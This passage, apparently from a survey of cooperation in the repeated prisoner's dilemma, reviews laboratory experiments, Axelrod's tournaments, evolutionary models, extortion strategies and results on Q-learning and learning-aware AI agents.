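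Critch and colleagues also left several pairings unresolved, including FairBot against the program that gives the benefit of the doubt. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in their proof system, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, whatever the length of the searches. Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the earlier paper's easy examples, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would be met with defection. Critch and colleagues thought that this program would cooperate with a constant cooperator. With long enough searches, it defects against every program. A proof that it will defect satisfies its condition, because any claim about what would follow from its cooperation is automatically true if it never cooperates.

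## Experiments with people

People can't read each other's code, so laboratory experiments mainly test the theories of single and repeated games. In single games against strangers, a fair number of people cooperate at first, but most of them stop after a few games. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had students play up to ten single games for money, each against a new partner. He paired them so that a player's choices could not affect anyone they would meet later. About 26 per cent cooperated in the first game, but only 6 or 7 per cent did in the seventh.

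*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a later survey, shows the same decline in pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how the chance that a person cooperates in the first round depends on the payoffs, δ and the number of games the person has already played. A "game" means all the rounds played with one partner. The table applies their estimates to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

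| Chance of cooperating in round 1 | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round (δ = 0)** | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| **δ = 0.5** | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| **δ = 0.9** | 58% | 63% | 75% |

The last column is the least certain, because many of the experiments ended before the fifteenth game.

If people cooperated in single games only because they cared about their partner's payoff, practice should make little difference. The decline in cooperation is easier to explain if they were willing to cooperate with a cooperator and learned that few others would cooperate. Dal Bó suggests that they may also have brought habits from ordinary life, where people rarely know that they are dealing with each other for the last time, and needed a few games to adjust.

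### Ending the game at random

Experimenters can't run an endless game, but they can keep everyone from knowing which round will be the last. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the now-standard method, in which a random draw with known odds decides after each round whether there will be another. The probability of another round serves as δ. In Dal Bó's sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone. Players might still have overestimated how long such games last, so he asked people to guess the length. About 93 per cent guessed correctly or too low.

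In an early experiment by Roth and Murnighan, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. In their follow-up experiment, cooperation rose from 18 to 29 per cent, and was higher, at 37 per cent, when δ was 0.5. But their subjects faced a fixed strategy run by the experimenter, played only one game at each δ, and competed for a prize that went to the best player, which gave them a reason to outscore others instead of simply collecting points. Dal Bó and Fréchette think that inexperience explains much of the weak effect. In their pooled estimates, the same increase in δ adds about 13 percentage points to cooperation in a person's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

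A higher δ also makes the game longer on average, so even a strong effect of δ would not show that people respond to an uncertain ending. To separate the two explanations, Dal Bó had 198 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play games that ended at random after an average of one, two or four rounds, and another 192 play games of exactly one, two or four rounds. The table leaves out each student's first three games under each rule.

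| Cooperation rate | Random ending | Fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Two rounds expected, round 1** | 31% | 13% |
| **Four rounds expected, round 1** | 46% | 35% |
| **Four rounds expected, round 4** | 35% | 11% |

In round 1 both groups could expect equally long games, but people cooperated more when the ending was random than when it was known in advance. The difference was much larger by round 4, when players who knew it was the last round cooperated about as often as those who met only once.

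Dal Bó also used two similar payoff tables. Cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.45 in the first table and at least 0.54 in the second. At δ = 0.5, both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds under the first table and in 3 per cent under the second. The students probably did not calculate these thresholds, but seem to have learned from playing whether cooperation was worthwhile.

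The fixed games fit the theory less well. Backward induction predicts defection in all four rounds, but a third of players cooperated in the first round. With practice, cooperation across all four rounds fell from about 31 per cent in the first three games to between 15 and 21 per cent in the last three. Other researchers who ran ten-round games also found high cooperation at the start and a decline towards the end.

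Opening with cooperation could be rational. In Dal Bó's four-round games, a player who cooperates until the last round does at least as well as one who always defects if the chance of facing grim trigger is at least 22 per cent under one payoff table or 28 per cent under the other. Since 35 per cent of players opened with cooperation, a player could reasonably believe the chance was that high, though some of those players would have defected before the end. Kreps and colleagues used this kind of doubt about the other player to explain cooperation in games of fixed length.

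The folk theorem often assumes that players can coordinate on a public random signal, so Dal Bó displayed a new random number at the front of the room every ten seconds and told the students they could use it to choose their actions. As far as he could tell, they ignored it.

### When cooperation takes hold

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested what happens when people have plenty of time to learn by having 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. The table lists the six combinations of R and δ by critical belief, p*, the lowest probability of facing grim trigger at which trying to cooperate is worthwhile. The last two columns show how often students cooperated in round 1.

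| δ | R | Critical belief p* | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | None: cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

The incentives explain little about how students played their first game. A student facing the second-best conditions for cooperation was about as likely to cooperate as one in a game where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Differences emerged with practice. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29 per cent early in the session to under 6 per cent after about 110 rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but p* was above 1/2, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. It rose only where p* was below 1/2, from 47 to 71 per cent.

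Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that experienced players cooperate only if cooperation is an equilibrium, but that this is not enough. A p* below 1/2 isn't enough either. In three of the nine sessions that met this condition, fewer students cooperated in the last game than in the first. Only the most favourable combination led to high cooperation in every session.

Strategic uncertainty still predicts behaviour better than the equilibrium threshold alone. The cooperation rate was 39 per cent with R at 48 and δ at 0.5, and 61 per cent with R at 40 and δ at 0.75, as the critical beliefs of 0.38 and 0.27 would suggest. Yet δ was further above the lowest value at which cooperation is an equilibrium in the first case, by 0.42 compared with 0.35. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo found further evidence for this in their experiments, where changing the sucker's payoff changed how often people cooperated,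 although that payoff does not affect whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Chance seems to account for some of the remaining variation. A student whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game, depending on the payoffs and δ. In most combinations of payoffs and δ, a long game also made students more willing to cooperate in the next one, even though its length was random and gave no information about later games. A few early defections or a run of short games can therefore lead one group to cooperate less than another with the same incentives.

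### The strategies people use

Two players who cooperate in every round could be using tit for tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation, and their moves alone don't show which. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore estimated which mixture of six well-known strategies best fitted the students' later games, allowing for occasional mistakes. Always defecting and tit for tat together accounted for about 80 per cent of the data. Grim trigger accounted for some of the rest, but its estimated share was so small that the true share could have been zero.

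Tit for tat can be subgame-perfect against itself only if T − R equals P − S, and none of the six combinations meets that condition. Many people therefore seem to use a strategy whose punishments are not worth carrying out, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. They may punish out of habit or anger, or they may not have compared retaliation with forgiveness.

### Noise, strangers and messages

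In most of these experiments, players saw exactly what their partner had done. Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette replaced this information with an imperfect public signal and found that people cooperated more when the signal was more accurate, as the theory of monitoring predicts. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, players accurately saw which action was carried out, but the experimenters sometimes changed it from the one the partner had chosen. People overlooked single defections more often and returned to cooperation more readily after punishing, which makes sense when a defection may be unintended.

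John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested whether cooperation can survive without fixed partners. At δ = 0.9, people cooperated 55 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner throughout a game, and 6 per cent when they got a new partner after every round. In theory, the threat of defection spreading through the group can sustain cooperation among strangers, but it did not do so in this experiment.

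Gary Charness found that pairs settled on the better equilibrium in a stag hunt when one player could send the other a message beforehand. In the repeated dilemma, choosing between grim trigger and constant defection is itself a stag hunt when players are patient enough, so a believable message could remove the doubt that p* measures. Such assurance is not enough in a single prisoner's dilemma, but Charness, Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin found that pairs often reached mutual cooperation when an added stage let players arrange payments to each other.

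### Groups sorted by measured intelligence

Better reasoners seem to cooperate more in some games and less in others. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that people who are better at backward induction play the centipede game more as the theory predicts. Stephen Burks and colleagues found that people with higher test scores sent more money in a game where the first player can send money to the second and hope for some in return, although the subgame-perfect prediction is to send nothing. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, and theory does not determine which one better reasoners will play.

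Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this directly and found that intelligence had a large effect on cooperation in the long run. Their 2016 working paper of the same title describes the design. Students at the University of Warwick first took a Raven test, completing 30 visual patterns of increasing difficulty. Two days later, those who had scored above the median came to one session and the rest to another. Nobody told them how the groups had been formed, and of about 100 students asked afterwards, only one or two guessed.

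In the main experiment, 66 students played in high-scoring groups and 64 in low-scoring groups, with four sessions of each. Every student played a series of repeated games against randomly chosen members of their own group. The payoffs were 50, 48, 25 and 12, and δ was 0.75, the combination at which the New York students had cooperated most.

Over the first five games, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates and did not differ in how often they opened with cooperation. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues estimate that 4 per cent of the high scorers and 44 per cent of the low scorers were using constant defection over the last five games.

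Against the mix of strategies in the low-scoring groups, constant defection earned about 29 points a round, while a strategy such as tit for tat earned about 36. More than half of the students in these groups were already playing strategies of this kind, far above the critical belief of 0.16. But the students could not see these proportions, because they knew only what their own partners had done.

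### Why the groups diverged

Proto and colleagues trace the difference to what players did after both had cooperated. Defecting then gains 2 points immediately but, if the partner uses grim trigger, loses an expected 69 points later. Across their experiments at this δ, players defected after only about 2.5 per cent of rounds of mutual cooperation, but lower scorers did so more often. Each defection could end cooperation with the current partner and make that partner warier in the next game, so a small difference in the error rate could grow into a large difference between groups. The researchers compare these errors to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it.

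After a partner defected, high-scoring students were, if anything, slightly more likely to retaliate, which may have taught their partners not to defect again. They also took less time to cooperate than to defect, as though cooperation had become their default. In the low-scoring groups, the two choices took about the same time.

If lower scorers struggle to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss, the difference should disappear in games without that conflict. Proto and colleagues tested this with other groups of students. In a repeated stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, high and low scorers both cooperated almost from the start. In a game where two players could compromise for 48 points each, but either could get 52 by breaking the compromise, high scorers compromised more often.

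They also ruled out the possibility that more intelligent people simply like to cooperate. When another 110 students played the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.5, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one high-scoring session, where it rose.

The supposed errors may not all have been errors. Proto and colleagues count any defection after mutual cooperation as a mistake because it doesn't fit any of the strategies they identified. A player who deliberately took the 2 points, hoping to be forgiven or expecting the game to end soon, would look the same in the data. Either way, these players misjudged how much they would lose by defecting.

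### How far the intelligence result goes

The students in each session kept meeting one another, so a few unlucky early games could affect the whole group, and there were only four sessions of each kind. The high scorers also played faster and got through more games, but this explained only part of the gap. When Proto and colleagues compared games at the same level of experience, constant defection still made up 21 per cent of strategies among high scorers and 43 per cent among low scorers. The two groups had similar personality scores and backgrounds, but researchers cannot assign intelligence at random, and high scorers may have differed in other, unmeasured ways.

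In an earlier comparison of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities, Garett Jones also found that cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every 100 points on the average entrance-test score. Students at different universities differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself.

In the best check so far, the same research team repeated the experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). High-scoring groups again learned to cooperate faster and reached almost full cooperation. Low-scoring groups still cooperated less, but unlike those at Warwick they improved steadily. The effect therefore had the same direction in a second country, though its size seems to vary.

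About half of the Heidelberg participants played in mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, cooperation in these groups was about 22 percentage points higher than in the low-scoring groups and 10 points lower than in the high-scoring ones. Mixing raised average earnings, though low scorers gained and high scorers lost. High scorers in mixed groups also became less willing to cooperate with a partner who had just defected on them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which more frequent errors make harsh strategies, especially constant defection, more attractive. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's experiment, errors made people more forgiving. Proto and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because punishing a careless partner may make them more careful, whereas punishing a partner for errors the experimenter introduced achieves nothing.

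All these players had to judge their partners from their play alone. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners had lower ability. Cooperation therefore depends on what sophisticated players believe about each other, as well as on how well they reason. A capable player who expects the other to make mistakes has less reason to try cooperating, a problem that is ruled out when theorists assume common knowledge of rationality.

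Personality mattered less. When Proto and colleagues sorted students by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups opened with cooperation about 10 percentage points more often, but the gap mostly closed with practice. More conscientious groups cooperated less, which the researchers attribute to caution, since cooperating risks the sucker's payoff.

### From students to firms and states

The stakes in these experiments were small. At New York University, defecting on a cooperator gained a student between 1 and 11 cents, and cooperating with a defector cost 8 cents. Students earned about 26 dollars on average, which gave them some reason to pay attention, but none of them risked anything like bankruptcy or defeat in a war. Increasing all four payoffs in proportion may change behaviour, because a player who can't survive one bad round has to give more weight to the sucker's payoff.

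Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes. Dal Bó could change the stopping rule while holding the payoffs and expected length constant, which nobody can do for an arms race or a cartel. Such experiments give good reason to believe that cooperation is more likely when the ending is uncertain, the reward for cooperation is higher, and information about the other player's past actions is more accurate. They don't provide a cooperation rate that can be applied to two governments, because the governments' δ and payoffs are unknown and they may disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma at all.

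The effect of experience is harder to apply to firms and states, because the students learned by starting again with dozens of new partners, and few firms or states get that chance. In the pooled estimates, raising δ from 0 to 0.9 adds only 15 percentage points to cooperation in a person's first game, compared with 65 in the fifteenth. Governments facing a new kind of rivalry may be closer to the first-game figure. Unlike the students, they can negotiate, consult advisers and study past cases before they act. But a government or company is made up of many people who may disagree or be replaced, so it may have more trouble than a single student in following the same strategy for long.

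## Computer tournaments, evolving populations and learning algorithms

In a computer simulation, researchers can play thousands of games between strategies they know exactly, whereas experimenters have to infer people's strategies from their moves. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma do best.

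For the first tournament, game theorists from several disciplines submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the simplest and won with an average of about 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that steady mutual cooperation would have earned. Axelrod published the results, invited new entries and received 62. In the second tournament, each game had a small chance of ending after every round. The entrants knew what had won before and could design programs to beat it, but tit for tat won again.

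Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the other player, but it won the tournament with the highest average score across its games. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places, largely because they earned about 600 points in each game against one another. Tit for tat did well among them because it retaliated immediately, so other programs gained little by exploiting it, and it resumed cooperation as soon as the other program did.

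This success depended on the other entrants. The table shows total scores in three small tournaments with the same rules as Axelrod's first.

| Entrants | Tit for tat | Always defect | Always cooperate | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat, always defect** | 799 | 404 | – | – |
| **The same, with always cooperate** | 1,399 | 1,404 | 1,200 | – |
| **The same, with grim trigger as well** | 1,999 | 1,608 | 1,800 | 1,999 |

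Adding a single unconditional cooperator to the tournament gives the constant defector enough points to win, and adding another reciprocator stops it from winning. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament. Somebody entered it in the second, where it finished 24th. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all the settings they tried.

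### Recovering from mistakes

Axelrod's programs always carried out the action they chose. When players can make mistakes, a single mistake makes two cooperating tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another mistake occurs. The next mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game, the two players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points per round, however rare the mistakes are.

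Researchers soon found strategies that cope better with mistakes. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists generous tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift as the next champions after tit for tat.

Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. If it forgives with probability 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If it forgave more often, other players could exploit it. A patient player who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates, so defecting brings no net gain on average as long as the probability of retaliation is at least 2/3. ε-grounded FairBot had to meet the same condition.

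Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. If both players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating.

| | Average against own copy, with very rare mistakes | Average against constant defection | What the constant defector averages |
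|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| **Generous tit for tat (forgives 1/3)** | Nearly 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | Nearly 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

With these payoffs, win-stay lose-shift barely fails to deter defection. A defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in the next round, so the loss doesn't quite offset the gain if later points count for less. If R were slightly higher, sufficiently patient players would have no reason to defect. Two rounds of mutual defection as punishment, instead of one, would also be enough for any δ above about 0.62.

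### Selection instead of reasoning

Strategies in a tournament face a fixed set of opponents, but in an evolutionary simulation the mix of opponents changes as successful strategies become more common. The usual model is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Selection takes the place of reasoning, so nobody in the population has to understand the game or predict anyone's choice. This selection could represent biological reproduction, firms copying successful rivals, or the failure of firms that do badly.

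Suppose that a population contains only grim trigger and constant defection, and that δ is 0.9. Grim trigger then spreads if its share of the population is above 1/17, the same value as the critical belief, and dies out if its share is below that. The starting shares from which a strategy takes over are its basin of attraction, so grim trigger's basin covers 16/17 of the possible shares and constant defection's covers the remaining 1/17.

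Strategies that exploit weaker ones can eliminate the opponents they depend on. When Axelrod let the entries in his second tournament reproduce in proportion to their scores, the eighth-place program, which exploited weaker programs, spread at first. It declined as those programs died out, and tit for tat became the most common strategy.

In a population that plays tit for tat without mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so they can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum used payoff ties like this to prove that no single strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game. Boyd later showed that occasional mistakes break the ties by making the strategies behave differently.

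Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, asked which strategies can resist every mixture of invaders up to some fixed size when players are very patient and mistakes are very rare. Strategies that never forgive, including constant defection and grim trigger, fail this test. Two grim-trigger players defect for ever after a single mistake, while forgiving invaders return to cooperation and earn more. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that any symmetric strategy that passes must return to almost constant cooperation after every history, and that win-stay lose-shift passes. This result gives a reason to expect cooperation over defection, which the folk theorem does not. But people rarely use win-stay lose-shift in experiments, as Dal Bó and Pujals acknowledge, so selection in this model doesn't describe how people arrive at their strategies.

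### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the last round can fix the relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes them as a newly discovered way to manipulate an opponent in a game that researchers had studied for decades.

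The table shows one such strategy for a very long game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The third column gives the extortioner's probability of cooperating next, with 1 subtracted if the extortioner has just cooperated.

| Last round | Probability of cooperating next | Change | (Extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| **Only the other defected** | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
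| **Only the extortioner defected** | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes must average zero over a long game, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Each number in the last column is 26 times the corresponding change, so those numbers must average zero too. The extortioner's average payoff therefore exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as the other player's does.

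If the other player always defects, both get 1. If the other player cooperates at random half the time, the extortioner averages 2.56 and the other player 1.52. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the other player 1.91. A player who cares only about their own payoff should therefore cooperate every time, even though the extortioner gains three times as much from it. They can lower the extortioner's payoff only by lowering their own.

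Extortioners do badly against each other. If each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, neither can gain anything, and both average 1. Tit for tat also holds an extortioner to 1, because it gives both players the same average. A rare extortioner therefore does badly in a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 from one another. Unconditional cooperators can invade a population of extortioners, because they average 1.91 against extortioners, who average only 1 against each other. If these are the only two strategies, the extortioners settle at 4/9 of the population.

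Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that selection in large populations favours generous zero-determinant strategies over extortionate ones. A generous player accepts a larger shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 than its opponent does, for example twice as large. In that case, a constant defector averages 1.89 and the generous player 0.78, so the defector would do better by cooperating. Two generous players both average 3, which is why they persist where extortioners don't. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution. According to *The Art of War*, they also found that such strategies can be effective if players can recognise their opponents' types and adjust their play accordingly.

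An extortioner who doesn't meet other extortioners can still do well. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. People cooperated with both kinds at similar rates once they had learned. Evolution works against extortioners because they have to play against copies of themselves. A single powerful player dealing with many weaker ones doesn't have this problem.

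### Algorithms that learn from their payoffs

Learning agents choose their strategies through trial and error. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, such as "both cooperated last round". The algorithm usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally picks one at random. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

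new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9 and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation is 10. The algorithm defects, gets 5, and reaches a situation in which its best estimate is 12. The new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (5 + 0.9 × 12), or about 10.9.

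When two algorithms learn independently, each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Early on, neither punishes defection reliably, so defecting scores 1 or 2 points more than cooperating and has little effect on later rounds. Once both have learned to defect, an algorithm that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1, which reinforces defection. To escape, both would have to start cooperating at about the same time and also learn to punish defection.

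Economists have studied Q-learning mainly in simulated pricing. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave the algorithms the same prisoner's dilemmas that people had played in laboratories. T, P and S were 50, 25 and 12, as in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment at New York University. They combined three values of R with four of δ. They used existing data on people where they could and recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to supply the missing data.

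For each combination, they trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms that remembered one round. Training stopped when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in all. The table shows how often people cooperated across all their games, and then how often the trained algorithms did.

| People / algorithms | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.5** | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
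| **δ = 0.75** | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
| **δ = 0.9** | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| **δ = 0.95** | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People and the algorithms both responded to δ and R mostly in line with theory, but people cooperated more in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The difference was largest at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where the critical belief is only 0.27. People may do better in such games because they have a lifetime's experience of cooperation and can guess what a partner means by a move, whereas the algorithms begin with nearly arbitrary estimates.

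The comparison with people also depends on how much the algorithms explore. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random trials of each action in each situation from 20 to 1,000, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48. But at δ = 0.9 and R = 40, the same change reduced the algorithms' cooperation from 39 to about 20 per cent.

### Cooperation without effective punishment

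The algorithms also differed from people in the strategies they used. When δ was at least 0.9 and R at least 40, tit for tat, grim trigger and their variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's strategies. Few algorithms learned tit for tat and almost none learned grim trigger. Many learned win-stay lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round.

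Two players who use win-shift lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48, win-shift lose-shift was the most common strategy both for δ = 0.9, with a share of 56 per cent, and for δ = 0.95, with 64 per cent. It is never in equilibrium with itself, because a player who defects when the other cooperates gets 50 instead of 48 and returns to the same situation two rounds later.

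Kasberger and colleagues explain how algorithms can learn to cooperate. While both keep defecting, each algorithm's estimate of the payoff from defecting may fall below its untested estimate for cooperating. If both switch to cooperation at about the same time, each gets R and raises its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection. Once they have mostly stopped exploring, they may never discover that defecting at that point would give a higher payoff. This kind of cooperation comes from a coincidence in learning and incomplete exploration, so a better learner could exploit it.

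Win-stay lose-shift deters defection in some of these games. At R = 48, a player who defects against it gains 2 and loses 23 in the next round. At R = 32, the gain is 18 and the loss only 7, so defecting is profitable at every δ. This explains why heavily exploring algorithms don't learn the strategy at R = 32 and δ = 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an equilibrium there and find it surprising that the algorithms don't learn it.

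In the main simulations, each algorithm had one partner throughout its training. When the researchers rematched algorithms within groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

How researchers pair the algorithms can therefore affect both the amount of cooperation and the strategies that produce it. Simulations can show that an outcome is possible and trace the mechanism that produces it under stated assumptions, but not how often it happens in the world, because researchers choose the entrants, error rates and learning rules instead of sampling them from real firms or governments. If an outcome persists across many such choices, as the gap between people and these algorithms did under both ways of rematching, there is more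 reason to expect it elsewhere.

### Learning how the other agent learns

An independent learner asks what would pay best if the other agent stayed as it is. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed LOLA, a method that also takes into account how the other agent will learn. A LOLA agent predicts the other's next learning step, works out how its own strategy would affect that step, and adjusts its strategy to do well afterwards. In symbols, if θ₁ and θ₂ describe the two strategies and V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent increases

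V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the other agent's predicted step and depends on θ₁. If the first agent reciprocates, the other learns that cooperation pays and cooperates more. An ordinary learner gives itself no credit for this effect, but a LOLA agent does.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and a discount factor of 0.96. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost the same as the −2 from mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 from mutual cooperation, and played tit for tat with a probability of 81 per cent.

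| Row's payoff, Column's payoff | Column learns ordinarily | Column uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Row learns ordinarily** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Row uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA whichever of the two learning methods the other agent uses. Choosing between the methods is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the dominant choice also leads to the best outcome for both agents.

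A LOLA agent must know the other's exact strategy to predict its next learning step. In a game where two agents collect coins and lose points when the other takes their colour, LOLA agents with this information took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate the other's strategy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent also assumes the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA.

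In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) removed the need for access to the other agent's strategy. Their agents observe many consecutive games while the other agent learns, and train on the total payoff from all of them. An action that lowers an agent's payoff now can therefore be worthwhile if it changes how the other agent plays later.

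Against an ordinary learner, such an agent learns an extortion strategy much like Press and Dyson's. It makes cooperating the learner's best option and keeps most of the gain. When Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became cooperative, because each could still learn and the other rewarded it for cooperating more. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would have ended up in mutual defection.

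The learning-aware agents came to cooperate only when the group also included ordinary learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, everyone kept defecting because nobody could observe how a learner responds to different treatment. In mixed groups, the presence of ordinary learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from constant defection to extortion, and their encounters with each other then led them from extortion to cooperation.

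This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they predict only a few of each other's learning steps, but not when they predict many. An agent that predicts many steps models its opponent as an ordinary learner that it can extort, and two agents that both attempt this earn little.

### Variety and hidden identities

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the 2024 one, obtained cooperation without designing separate kinds of learner. Their agents are small neural networks that read the history of the current game and can adapt to it while playing, which is called in-context learning. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, and it was not told which it was facing.

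The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. Weis and colleagues traced the reason in three stages, with ten runs of each:

- Agents that met only random fixed strategies learned to recognise an opponent's strategy and switch to the best reply within the game.
- A new agent that met only one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it, because an opponent that always looks for the best reply can be led into cooperating on unequal terms.
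- When two such extortioners trained against each other, each drew the other towards cooperation, both within games and from one game to the next.

Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told at the start what kind of opponent they faced, because they no longer had to work it out from play and could defect against other learners. Agents cooperated when they were uncertain about their opponent, because the uncertainty had made them adaptable enough for the opponent to influence. In program games, however, information about the opponent helps sustain cooperation, because a program can make its cooperation conditional on it.

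Weis and colleagues suggest that large AI models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also adapt to context and train on varied material. But the researchers tested only small networks in a two-action game of exactly 100 rounds. They treat 100 rounds as a good enough substitute for an endless game because networks of this size don't exploit the ending. More capable networks might exploit it, and cooperation could then unravel from the last round.

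## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

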